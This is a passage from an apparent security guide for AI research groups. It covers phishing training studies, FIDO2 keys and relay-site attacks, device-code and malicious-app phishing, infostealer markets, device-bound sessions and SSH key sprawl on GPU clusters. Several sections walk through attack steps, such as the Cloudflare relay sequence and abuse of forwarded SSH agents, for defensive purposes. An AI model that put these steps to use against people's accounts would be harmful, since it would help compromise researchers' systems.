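A mistake in the first row may never be noticed, because the researcher sent the files willingly and nothing on her machine changed. Checking through the second channel is therefore worth a day's delay when the request is for restricted code or unreleased weights. That channel should not be a phone number from the suspicious email, because the attacker may answer it.

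A virtual machine is a simulated computer that the researcher can delete after running untrusted code. Microsoft recommends using one for coding tests, and it also suits any unfamiliar repository. Code that runs there without incident may still be unsafe on the researcher's laptop. OtterCookie, the backdoor that Microsoft saw most often in fake interviews, can check whether it is inside a virtual machine and could behave differently there. It is also safer not to sign in to anything from the virtual machine, since signing in would give malware a credential to steal.

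Applicants may skip this check because they don't want their employer to know that they are looking for another job. If an organisation makes them ask the security team for a virtual machine, some will probably use their work laptops instead. The organisation should let any researcher start a virtual machine without giving a reason.

### How much awareness training helps

Most organisations try to prevent these mistakes with an annual course and simulated phishing, in which staff receive harmless imitation phishing messages and see a training page if they click. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested both at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. They analysed eight monthly campaigns in 2023 covering 19,789 employees, whom the hospital had randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training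 page after clicking, and the control group saw only an error page.

Averaged across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a notice about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy, and training made almost no difference to clicks on the holiday email. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

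The annual course had no measurable benefit. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier. The course takes 35 to 40 minutes, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. For a workforce of that size, that is roughly 12,000 hours a year.

The effect was probably small partly because few people read the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who didn't, although people who complete an exercise may be more careful anyway.

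Two other studies give little support to training, but neither is conclusive. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no significant effect among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. The untrained group had only 462 people, so chance could have moved its click rate by two or three points, enough to hide an effect as small as the one in San Diego. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found more repeat clickers with training than without it, 801 against 647, but the training was voluntary and the experiment didn't include a compulsory version.

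KnowBe4, which supplied San Diego's annual course, disagrees with these conclusions. *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Grimes's reply for the company, argues that such studies are limited and don't run training as KnowBe4 recommends, with simulated phishing at least monthly. It cites ten years of data from 70,000 customers, whose click rates fall from over 30% to under 5%. KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* reports that groups tested weekly improved 2.74 times as much as those tested less than once a quarter.

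Grimes discloses his bias, but the larger problem is that his figures lack a randomly chosen untrained group for comparison. Customers' click rates could fall because the test emails became easier to spot or because staff learned to recognise the tests. The San Diego study also sent a simulated email about once a month, so the objection about frequency doesn't explain its result. Grimes is right, though, that technical controls let some deception through. For example, a security key would not have stopped anyone from emailing software to Song.

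The content of the training page may matter too. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) followed 19,341 university staff through 17 campaigns. After allowing for lasting differences between people, they estimated that clicking once and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that explained the emotional pull of the message or urged staff to report it largely removed this increase, while pages that marked up the suspicious parts of the email made it slightly larger. The university didn't assign the pages at random, so this is weaker evidence than the San Diego trial.

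Reporting can protect colleagues even when training doesn't change who clicks. Rozema and Davis compared the timing of reports and clicks for each combination of email and training group. In 36% to 55% of these combinations, someone reported the message before anyone else clicked on it. A security team can respond to the first report by removing the email from other inboxes, so a reporting button and a quick response are worth having.

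None of these experiments included a recruiter who spends weeks on an applicant or an impostor who knows a colleague's project. A short practical session is a better use of researchers' time than another general course on spotting suspicious emails. The session would cover how to start the disposable machine, contact a colleague through a second channel and report a mistake.

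## Making sign-in resistant to phishing

Some researchers will type a password into a fake page, however good their training. Phishing-resistant authentication protects them anyway, because they sign in with a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* from NIST, the US standards institute, require such a method to keep secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

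### How a relay site defeats codes and push approvals

A relay site is a fake sign-in page whose operator signs in to the real site at the same moment as the victim. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet security company Cloudflare received text messages within one minute, all linking to a copy of the company's sign-in page. Cloudflare (2022) analysed the page and worked out how the attack would run:

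1. The employee types her username and password into the fake page, which forwards them to the attacker at once through the messaging service Telegram.
2. The attacker enters them on the real sign-in page.
3. At many companies, the real site then asks for a one-time code from a text message or an app. The fake page asks the employee for the same code.
4. She types it in, and the attacker copies it to the real site before it expires. The real site gives the attacker a session cookie.

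The attacker registered the fake page's domain less than 40 minutes before sending the messages, so Cloudflare's search for lookalike domains had not yet found it.

Push approvals fail at the third step. The real site sends a notification to the employee's phone, and she approves it because she believes she is signing in. Some services show a number on the sign-in page that the user must enter on the phone, but the fake page can display that number too. NIST doesn't count typed codes as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the session the user intended it for.

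### What a FIDO2 key signs

FIDO2 is a set of open standards for signing in to websites with a key pair. The private key can be stored in a hardware security key (a small USB or contactless device), a phone, a laptop or a password manager. A FIDO2 credential is also called a passkey, although many people use that word only for credentials stored in a phone or password manager.

When a researcher registers a security key with a site, the security key creates a key pair for that site's domain name. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public key. At each sign-in, the site sends a new random challenge. The browser passes the challenge and the page's domain to the security key, and the researcher touches the security key to approve the sign-in. The security key then signs data that covers the challenge and the address the browser is visiting. The site checks the signature with the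 public key and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

A relay site can copy a genuine challenge onto its own page, but it can't change the address that the browser reports. The security key has no credential for the fake domain, and if the fake page requests the real domain's credential, the browser blocks the request. The attacker gets a password but no signature. Reusing an old signature wouldn't work either, because each challenge works only once.

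Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the fake page. According to the company's logs, the attacker tried those passwords on the real site but failed because every employee needed a FIDO2 key. A very similar attack breached Twilio, a communications company, at about the same time. Cloudflare had accepted only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021 and wrote that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing since introducing the keys.

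That account comes from Cloudflare, which sells some of the products it credits. The incident is still good evidence, because the attacker already had three correct passwords and the key requirement stopped the sign-ins. A more recent review, *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026), concludes that attacks on passkeys take substantial effort and that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". Most of the successful campaigns in 2026 did not attack the key itself.

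### Hardware keys and synced passkeys

Hardware keys and synced passkeys both defeat relay sites, but they differ in ways that matter to technical staff. A hardware key keeps its private key in a chip that software can't read. A synced passkey is a private key that a password manager, such as Apple's or Google's, copies to all of the user's devices.

| | Hardware key | Synced passkey |
|---|---|---|
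| Enrolment | The user registers each key at each service | The user registers once per service, and her other devices receive a copy |
| Spares | A second key, kept away from the laptop | Her other devices |
| Loss | She signs in with the spare and removes the lost key | She restores the passkey through the syncing account |
| Copying by malware | The chip prevents it | Possible if the malware gets into the password manager |
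| Remote machines | Works in the laptop's browser, usually not in a browser on the cluster | The same |

Malware is a greater risk to sign-in keys on a research workstation than on most office laptops, because the workstation runs so much untrusted code that could copy them. NIST treats synced passkeys as exportable and requires non-exportable keys at its highest assurance level. Malware on the workstation can still steal a session opened with a hardware key, but it can't copy the key and use it to sign in later from another machine.

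A synced passkey is also only as safe as the account that syncs it. If a researcher keeps her work passkey in a personal account that she can recover with a text message, an attacker may be able to start by taking over that account. Two hardware keys are therefore the better choice for anyone who can change production code, administer a cluster or read unreleased weights. With single sign-on, this is not much work, because a researcher who uses the identity provider and three services outside it only has to register each key four times, once per service. For everyone else, synced passkeys in a password manager that the employer controls are a large improvement on codes.

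Both are hard to use on remote machines. A browser running on the cluster can't normally reach a key plugged into the laptop. A phone can approve a sign-in on another computer by scanning a QR code, but only if the two devices are within wireless range of each other, and the cluster is in a data centre. Researchers therefore often sign in on the laptop for a tool running elsewhere, and attackers have learned to exploit this.

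### Fallback methods and the help desk

Giving everyone a security key doesn't help if the site still accepts a code, because an attacker can choose "try another way" on the real site while the fake page asks the victim for the code. The attacker who targeted Cloudflare could not do this because the company didn't use codes. Once a researcher has registered a spare key, the organisation should delete the weaker methods from her account and set the identity provider to refuse them.

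Attackers have used the move to passkeys as a pretext for phishing. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes messages that led users to authorise the attacker's access, after which the attacker registered their own sign-in methods. *Microsoft 365 Passkey Phishing Leads to Cloud Breach* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the attackers then slowly stole business data from the cloud. If a service lets someone add a new key after signing in with only a code, an attacker can turn one stolen code into lasting access. Services should therefore require an existing key to add a new one, and tell the user about every addition.

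Account recovery is harder because some people who say they have lost their keys are telling the truth. A researcher might lose both keys at a conference the night before a deadline, and an attacker can tell the help desk the same story. Google's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) warns that attackers increasingly target IT support staff for the access their role gives them. An employee number or date of birth is weak evidence of identity, since an attacker can look it up or buy it.

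It is safer for the help desk to call the researcher back on the number already in the staff directory and have a colleague who knows her confirm the request. The help desk can then issue a temporary pass that expires within an hour and can only be used to register a new key. Anyone who controls a cluster should have to appear in person or wait a day. Spare keys keep such requests rare, so the help desk can take its time with each one.

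### Device-code sign-in

Device-code sign-in is designed for televisions, printers and other devices on which typing a password is difficult. The device requests a short code and displays it. The user opens the service's real website on a phone or laptop, enters the code and signs in. The service then sends an access token to the device that requested the code. Some command-line tools work the same way, which is convenient on a cluster login node without a browser.

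The attacker requests the code and sends it to the researcher under some pretext. The researcher enters it on the genuine website and touches her security key, which works normally because the address is correct. The service then sends the token to the attacker. *Making unphishable 2FA phishable* (mjg59, 2022) explained this problem using the sign-in for Amazon's cloud command-line tool, whose approval page showed only that an application or device had requested authorisation.

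*EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, by the security company Huntress, reports a 1,380% rise in these attacks, to almost 15 times as many, between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The later period is two months shorter, so if Huntress compared raw totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold. ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026) cites a count by another company, Push Security, in which the number of phishing pages using the technique grew about 37.5 times.

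Both increases began from a low base. In its review of email threats in the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft wrote that device-code phishing was "not yet at the scale" of the main trends. But criminals can now rent everything they need to run these attacks. One such service, EvilTokens, used AI to write its phishing messages, and Huntress found no two alike across 344 victim organisations in one wave. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that customers of these services need little or no technical skill.

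Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced in September that the company and its partners had disrupted that service. *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (Markovic, 2026), citing Huntress's research, reports that attackers were still using device codes in November, when they registered 468 Windows devices of their own in the organisations' Microsoft accounts. The pretext was a protected non-disclosure agreement, which a researcher discussing a collaboration or early access to a model might well expect.

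Registering a device gave the attackers a longer-lasting token that kept working after the victim changed her password, and could also satisfy rules that admit only registered devices. In ATT&CK terms, the attackers went from credential access to persistence with one code. Microsoft's security product had raised an incident for 25 of the 47 victims whose alerts Huntress could see, so an organisation should not rely on detection alone.

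The main remedy is to turn off device-code sign-in. Microsoft's documentation, quoted in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), describes it as rarely used by customers and frequently used by attackers. Microsoft's *Block authentication flows with Conditional Access policy* advises organisations to block it as completely as possible, starting with a trial that only records what the block would have stopped. In a research group, that trial will show which people and cluster tools still depend on device codes.

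The block can be incomplete in two ways. Microsoft's instructions from May 2026 include an exception for device registration, so that organisations can still enrol devices by code. An organisation that doesn't enrol devices this way should leave the exception out, because the November attackers registered devices. The block also covers only codes that Microsoft issues. If a cloud provider or code host issues its own, the company's identity provider receives an ordinary browser sign-in, and the defender has to change a setting at the other service, if that service has one.

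A tool running on a laptop doesn't need device codes. It can wait for the browser to return the token, a method known as a localhost redirect. As mjg59 points out, an attacker would then need access to the laptop to receive the token. Newer versions of Amazon's tool use localhost redirects by default. On a cluster, the researcher can sign in on the laptop and send the remote tool a short-lived credential, or the cluster can give each job its own identity.

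Where device codes must stay in use, partial measures help less than they seem to. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, a guide by Kasselman, Fett and Skokan from the body that sets internet standards, considers about a dozen. Short-lived codes slow attackers down, but an attacker can wait until the victim clicks a link before requesting the code. Short-lived access tokens offer limited protection if the attacker also receives a refresh token, which obtains new ones. The guide recommends FIDO sign-in with a Bluetooth check that the two devices are close together. For a login node, the more practical options are to accept codes only when the request comes from the cluster's own network and to limit what the resulting token can do.

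After such an attack, Elastic's *Entra ID AiTM Phishing-Kit Chain Detected* tells responders to remove the rogue device before they end the victim's sessions, because a device left in place can restore the attacker's access. Wiz's *How to Spot and Stop Rogue Device Joins* explains that requiring a second factor for device registration doesn't stop the attacker from registering a device, because the stolen token already records that the victim completed one. Wiz suggests allowing registration only from the organisation's own network or from devices that already meet its rules.

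### Malicious apps and tools that never ask for the key

Many services let users connect outside apps, such as a meeting assistant or a code-review bot. The user signs in and approves the list of permissions the app requests, and the service gives the app its own token. If the app is malicious, the attacker gets access through that token even though a security key protected the sign-in.

Google tracked a criminal group that phoned employees of many companies, posing as IT support. The callers guided each victim to a genuine page of Salesforce, a customer-records service, where the victim entered a code that connected the attackers' data-export program. In some cases the attackers named the program "My Ticket Portal" to fit the story. In June 2025 similar activity reached a Salesforce system at Google, one of the two companies that Cloudflare had cited for the success of hardware keys. The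 attackers took business contact details, most of them already public.

Google recommends letting only a few trusted administrators approve new apps, keeping a list of apps known to be safe, and restricting who can export data in bulk. Research groups can apply the same rules to their code host, chat and cloud storage. Approval needs to be quick, perhaps within a working day, or researchers will connect the apps to personal accounts instead.

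Command-line tools often send a stored token instead of asking for the key, and GitHub may count that token as a completed two-factor sign-in, as it did in the LiteLLM attack. An attacker can phish such a token by asking a researcher to paste it into a fake demo or leaderboard submission form. Cluster login nodes that accept passwords have the same weakness, so defenders should turn off password sign-in on them. When defenders replace stored tokens with short-lived credentials, they should require the key for the browser sign-in that issues those credentials.

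### One researcher's ways in

Suppose a researcher has a hardware key and her employer's records list her as protected. The table shows every way that she, or someone impersonating her, can get into her accounts.

| Way in | Requires the key? | What an attacker can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sign-in with password and key | Yes | Get the password but no signature | Keep, and register a spare |
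| Company sign-in with a code from an app | No | Relay the code | Remove this method |
| Help-desk reset | No | Claim to have lost the key | Call back, confirm and issue a limited pass |
| Device code for a cloud tool | Yes, but the attacker gets the token | Send her a code to enter | Block, or use a localhost redirect |
| Approval of a new app | Yes, but the app gets a token | Persuade her to approve it | Require an administrator's approval |
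| Code host with a text-message code | No | Relay the code | Require the key there too |
| Cluster login with a password | No | Ask for the password on a fake page | Turn off password sign-in |
| Model hub token | No | Ask her to paste it into a fake tool | Narrow its permissions and set an expiry date |

Three of the eight routes require the key, but it keeps an attacker out of only one. If the employer fixes everything except the code from the app, an attacker with a relay site can still reach the company account and everything behind single sign-on, just as if the account had no key. The attacker chooses the route, so the weakest one determines how well the account is protected. If Cloudflare had kept codes as a fallback, the three employees who gave away their passwords would probably have given away their codes as well.

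Huntress' *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping* describes two campaigns that succeeded this way, through sign-in methods that most Microsoft customers had never explicitly blocked. Some victims had access policies that looked correct but weren't.

The first five routes lead to the company account, so the employer should normally fix those first. Each of the others opens one system, though a code host where the researcher can publish releases may be just as urgent. To check the list, she can try to reach each system from a clean laptop without her security key. This test won't find device-code phishing or malicious apps, because both work even when she signs in with the key. To find those, the defender has to check the sign-in logs for device-code events and review the apps that users have approved.

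## Protecting sessions after sign-in

A security key protects only sign-in. After that, the session cookie alone identifies the researcher. Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that passwords, one-time codes and passkeys all produce the same kind of cookie, a short string of characters. An infostealer on the workstation can copy that cookie a minute after the researcher uses her security key.

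### What infostealers take

An infostealer usually searches a fixed list of places, sends off what it finds and may then delete itself. It takes passwords, cookies, autofill data and the tokens that web applications store in the browser. Many infostealers also search developers' folders. UT Austin's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* (2026) describes Dolphin X, a kit on sale since at least July 2026 and advertised as targeting more than 300 applications, including nine browsers, ten password managers and over 30 cloud command-line tools. Varonis, the security company that found it, studied the seller's control panel, not a live infection.

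JSCeal, malware that criminals distribute through fake installers for trading software, can replay stolen Google sessions and alter the victim's web traffic, according to The Hacker News' *JSCeal Malware Can Bypass Google Authentication Using Stolen Session Cookies* (2026).

Most infostealers run on Windows, but Macs and Linux machines are also at risk. In 2024, Google added a layer of encryption to Chrome's cookies on Windows, and malware developers quickly found ways around it. On a Mac, Chrome keeps its cookie key in the keychain, so malware often displays a fake system prompt to get the user's password. Linux desktops attract fewer mass-market infostealers, but the October LiteLLM release also came as container images, which normally run Linux. Google's *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) concedes that software alone cannot reliably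 prevent cookie theft on any operating system, because malware can read the same files and memory as the browser.

### How criminals sort and sell the data

Criminals call the data from one infected machine a log, and they sell logs in bulk or one at a time. Sellers give some away to attract subscribers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses one free batch, which appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026 and covered 5,871 machines in 162 countries. Okta, which sells sign-in services, found Google session tokens on 4,144 of the machines and Anthropic tokens on 404. 94% of the Google tokens and 29% of the Anthropic ones had not yet reached their expiry dates. Okta didn't test whether the tokens worked, and a provider may cancel a token before it expires.

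Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens is true only if Google's tokens count as AI-related, and Google uses the same token for mail and everything else. About 7% of the machines held Anthropic tokens, which is a better guide to how often a log contains a dedicated AI account.

Buyers of stolen cookies use software to pick out the accounts they want, then load the cookies into a browser designed to imitate the victim's. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that AI accounts have their own resellers, some of which offer refunds and bulk discounts. In August Anthropic warned that infostealers were hijacking Claude sessions. *Anthropic Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes thieves using up victims' paid allowances.

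Most infostealer logs used to go unread because there were so many, which gave a researcher's laptop some protection, but sellers now do part of the reading. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a shop where buyers can search in plain language by employer and type of access. Prices start at $0.25, and the log from a front-desk computer at a Canadian eye clinic, with 11 passwords and 574 cookies, cost $10. The security company Hudson Rock confirmed that some of the logs came from machines infected within the previous 24 hours, but it couldn't verify the shop's claim to hold tens of millions of logs.

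Dolphin X's seller advertises a daily list of victims ranked by value. A laptop with SSH keys and cloud credentials would rank high, because it can give an attacker access to a cluster or a research group's cloud account as well as the owner's email. UT Austin notes that universities have many temporary users and personal machines, and often issue credentials for the length of a project. These are good reasons to expect higher prices for researchers' logs, but they don't come from records of actual sales.

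Estimates of the whole trade are much rougher. *52 billion reasons to worry* (Williams, 2026) reports that NordVPN, which sells privacy software, counted 52.4 billion stolen cookies over one year. *Open database exposed 2 billion credential records, including session tokens* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a single unprotected database that a researcher found in November. These totals come from the security industry, not from the police or universities. They are also counts of records instead of people, so the clinic's one computer would have added 574 to NordVPN's total.

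### The Vercel breach

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts web applications, announced that an intruder had entered its internal systems. Vercel (2026) traced the intrusion to Context.ai, a small supplier of AI tools. A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's office assistant with a work account and approved every permission it requested. That approval gave Context.ai its own OAuth token for the account. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), someone broke into its cloud account in March and probably stole tokens belonging to several users.

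The attacker used one of those tokens to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal environment and read the environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Many of these variables contained keys to other services.

An infostealer probably started this chain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that an infostealer called Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, after the employee searched for cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that the intruder used them, mainly because its database contains no other infection at Context.ai. The inference is reasonable, but no database records every infection, and neither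 company's statement mentions an infostealer.

Hudson Rock also blamed the criminal group ShinyHunters. A Google analyst said in CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* that the person selling the data under that name was probably an imposter. Vercel's chief executive said in the same article that attackers were spreading malware to find keys to Vercel and other providers.

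Hudson Rock had the stolen logins more than a month before the breach became public, and argues that revoking them immediately would have prevented everything that followed. That depends on whether a warning would have reached Context.ai before the March intrusion. A security key could not have stopped the attacker at Vercel, because the attacker never had to sign in to Google as the employee. Vercel could have blocked this access by refusing such broad permissions to an unapproved app.

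### Shorter sessions and repeated checks

Defenders should set an absolute limit, which ends a session at a fixed time after sign-in. An idle limit ends a session only after a period without activity, so a thief can keep the session alive by using it. With an absolute limit of 12 hours, many stolen cookies would expire before a buyer received them, even if the shop's stock was only a day old. A thief who uses the cookie at once still gets most of the 12 hours.

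A researcher with a security key has to touch it about one extra time a day, provided that single sign-on covers her tools. But a website reached through single sign-on issues its own cookie and decides how long it lasts. If the company session ends after 12 hours but the code host's session lasts for weeks, a thief who steals the code host's cookie can use it for weeks. The defender therefore has to check the session length at each important service.

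Signing out doesn't always end a session promptly. Some services issue signed tokens that their servers accept without checking a central list of sessions, so a token may keep working until it expires, even after the user has clicked "sign out everywhere". Okta found that most of these tokens last from a few minutes to an hour, but some last for months or years.

Re-authentication means asking the researcher for their security key again before a sensitive act, such as creating an API token, registering a new key or downloading unreleased weights. It prevents a thief from using a stolen short-lived cookie to gain lasting access. It doesn't protect anything the session can already read, which for most researchers includes private code and mail. The prompts have to be rare, or researchers will approve them without reading, including those triggered by malware.

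Device checks refuse a cookie that arrives from the wrong machine or network. A strict rule, such as accepting only the employer's network addresses, stops a thief from replaying the cookie elsewhere, but it requires travelling researchers to connect through the employer's VPN. Looser checks compare the location or browser type with earlier visits. Helme considers these signals noisy and easy to change. Thieves can route their traffic through the victim's area, and a researcher attending a conference can trigger a false alarm.

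### Binding the session to the machine

A device-bound session uses cookies that last only minutes, which nobody can renew without a private key in the machine's hardware. The web standards body W3C is developing a common method, and Chrome already uses it:

1. After the researcher signs in, the site invites her browser to register the session.
2. The browser creates a key pair in the machine's security hardware, which is the Trusted Platform Module on a Windows PC or the Secure Enclave on a Mac. It sends the site the public key.
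3. The site issues a cookie that lasts, for example, ten minutes.
4. When the cookie expires, the browser signs a new challenge with the private key. The site checks the signature and issues another cookie.

The browser uses a private key stored in the computer's hardware to renew the session cookie every few minutes, without the researcher noticing. Malware can still copy the cookie, but it can't copy the key out of the hardware, so the stolen cookie stops working within minutes.

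Chrome has supported Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) on Windows since version 145 (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). In May, Google made DBSC the default for Workspace and personal accounts in Chrome on Windows (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Chrome 147 added support on Macs, but the rollout was slower. Helme found that Google had put his Mac in a comparison group with the feature switched off (*Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*).

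Tying login sessions to devices is still not supported on Linux, which many research workstations run. Vercel's chief technology officer said in November that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported the method (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*). As of February, the developers of Firefox and Safari had not taken a position on it (Chromestatus, 2026, *Intent to Ship*).

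Websites have to add support too, and few have. Report URI, a web security company, has offered device binding at every login since 1 September. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that 67.7% of the company's active sessions were bound three weeks later, though Helme warns that its users are mostly developers and security professionals. Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET Core has only experimental support, according to *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026). Vercel began its own rollout in November and is working on similar protection for its command-line tool. Of the identity providers that have described their progress, Google is the furthest along. Okta took part in Google's trials and still considers device binding to be at an early stage.

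If the browser or machine doesn't support binding, the site issues an ordinary cookie without telling the user, so a defender can't assume that a session is bound. Google Workspace administrators can check their audit logs, which record each binding. Google reports a "significant reduction" in theft of bound sessions but gives no figure, so the case for binding still rests more on its design than on published results.

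### What malware on the machine can still do

Binding a session to the researcher's laptop stops a thief from using it elsewhere, but not on the laptop itself. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) states that any program running as the user can probably still request signatures from the hardware. Malware can therefore keep renewing the cookie, or send its requests through the researcher's browser, for as long as it remains on the laptop. Chrome's developers accept this because malware that has to act on the laptop is easier to detect than a thief using the session from another machine, though this helps only if somebody is monitoring the laptop.

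Malware already present when the researcher signs in can defeat binding by registering the session with a key that the attacker controls. Single sign-on leaves a similar gap. If she is already signed in to her identity provider, malware can often open a new session at another site without a password or a touch of her security key. It can then bind that session to its own key and send both to the attacker. The W3C draft closes this gap by making the second site accept only the key already registered with the identity provider. In April, Ackerman and colleagues listed that protection among the features still in development.

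Binding also covers only browser sessions. It would not have protected the OAuth token in the Vercel breach, because that token was on Context.ai's servers. Binding doesn't protect the API tokens in a researcher's files either.

### A theft noticed after five days

Suppose a researcher signs in to her code host at 9:00 on Monday, and an infostealer copies the cookie moments later. Her security team discovers the theft at 9:00 on Saturday, 120 hours later, and cancels all her sessions. The table shows how long the attacker could use her account if a bound cookie lasts ten minutes, she signs in every weekday morning under the 12-hour rule, and her laptop is on for ten hours each weekday.

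| Session | Malware copies the cookie once and stops | Malware stays on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 60 hours, with a new cookie each day |
| Device-bound | 10 minutes | 50 hours, only through her laptop |

If the malware runs only once, the 12-hour limit cuts the attacker's time by 90%, and binding removes almost all of it. If the malware stays on the machine, both help much less, and finding it quickly matters more than the session settings.

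A fast attacker can also do more harm than the hours suggest. In twelve hours, an attacker can copy every private repository the researcher can open. Ten minutes is enough to create an API token that outlasts the session, unless the code host requires her security key first. The team should therefore use a clean machine to cancel the sessions and any tokens created since Monday.

UT Austin warns that session cookies and cloud tokens survive a password reset. Under the 30-day rule, a team that changed only the password could therefore leave the attacker with another 25 days of access.

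On Linux workstations, sessions can't be bound to the device. The best substitute is to end sessions on the company account, the code host and the cloud console 12 hours after sign-in, even if they are active, and to require a touch of a security key before anyone can create a token. Accepting those sessions only from the employer's network would also stop most buyers of a stolen log from using them. On Windows and Macs, binding is worth turning on wherever a service offers it, since it requires no extra work from the researcher, but the 12-hour limit should stay for services that don't offer it.

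## Controlling SSH access between laptops and GPU clusters

Most researchers reach a GPU cluster over SSH, which shorter browser sessions don't affect. An SSH key works until someone removes its public half from the cluster, and often nobody does. *Using sshproxy*, a set of training slides from NERSC, a US national supercomputing centre, says that ordinary keys "never expire" and that the centre no longer allows them.

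### How keys accumulate

An account's `authorized_keys` file can list any number of public keys, one per line. A researcher can add a key to her own account in a few seconds without asking an administrator, and the entry usually has no expiry date.

A researcher adds a line to her `authorized_keys` file on the cluster for her first laptop, then others for its replacement and her home desktop. Sometimes she copies an old private key to the new machine instead, and the cluster can't distinguish the copies. She may also leave a private key on the cluster so that jobs there can fetch code from a private repository. When a project ends, she has no reason to remember the account that a partner university gave her. When she changes jobs, her employer closes her company account, but a cluster that keeps its own list of users may still accept her key.

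Automated scripts often use keys without a passphrase, because nobody is there to type one. *How to setup SSH connections*, in the documentation for AiiDA, a tool that runs scientific workflows on remote machines, lists such a key as the "easier, less safe" option. Davenport (2026) points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that a cluster's administrators can see the public key, but not whether the private key has a passphrase or which machines hold it.

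A thief who copies the whole SSH folder also learns where to use the keys. The `known_hosts` file lists the machines the researcher has connected to, and the `config` file often gives the username and key for each. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, can scramble the names in `known_hosts` but doesn't by default, according to its manual page, *ssh_config(5)*.

### The supercomputer intrusions of 2020

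In May 2020, intruders used stolen SSH credentials to move through research computing centres across Europe. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports that nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres were affected. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quotes the response team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which links research computing centres, describing the attacker as "hopping from one victim to another".

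Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, had 400 users, half of them students. Researchers typically start on a university cluster like Balena and later get accounts on larger machines, so someone who steals one person's keys may be able to enter several centres. A warning about the national supercomputer ARCHER reached Bath late on 11 May. The next day the team found that intruders had used an account to enter Balena from another centre. Meanwhile, another British centre reported that its intruder had gained access to root, the administrator account that can read every file on a machine.

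Bath took Balena offline on 13 May and reopened it nine days later. The team found signs that the intruders had done preparatory work, but no evidence either way on whether they had taken anything. It never learned which flaw the intruders had used to become root, and Davenport wrote in 2026 that the wider academic community still didn't know.

Bath made the affected users change their passwords, which doesn't stop someone with a copied key. Staff at another supercomputer, Isambard, suggested disabling every SSH key, since keys were the likely means of spread. Davenport noted that this would significantly inconvenience users. The decision would have been much easier if the keys had been due to expire that night anyway.

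EGI concluded that the attackers wanted computing power to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage, but he offers no evidence of another aim. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers also used some machines as proxies and SSH tunnels. These could have helped them prepare further intrusions or hide where the mining traffic went.

### How an intruder uses a forwarded agent

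Researchers often need to connect from one remote machine to another, for example to copy checkpoints between clusters. They could put a private key on the first machine, but anyone who broke into it could then copy the key. Agent forwarding lets them connect without leaving a copy there:

1. On the laptop, a program called `ssh-agent` keeps the unlocked private keys in memory and makes signatures on request.
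2. When the researcher connects to a login node with forwarding switched on, SSH creates a socket there, a special file through which programs can send requests back to the agent.
3. From the login node, she connects to another cluster, which asks for a signature.
4. The request travels back to her laptop, the agent signs it, and the other cluster lets her in.

When a researcher forwards her SSH agent to a cluster's login node, an ordinary agent can't distinguish her requests from an intruder's. Other users of the node can't normally open the agent's socket, but an intruder who has taken over her account there or become root can. The intruder can't copy her keys, because the agent returns only signatures. But while she is connected, the intruder can sign in as her wherever any key in the agent works, which may include her code host as well as the clusters. After she disconnects, the intruder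 can no longer use the agent, but any connections already opened stay open, and any keys the intruder has added to accounts still work.

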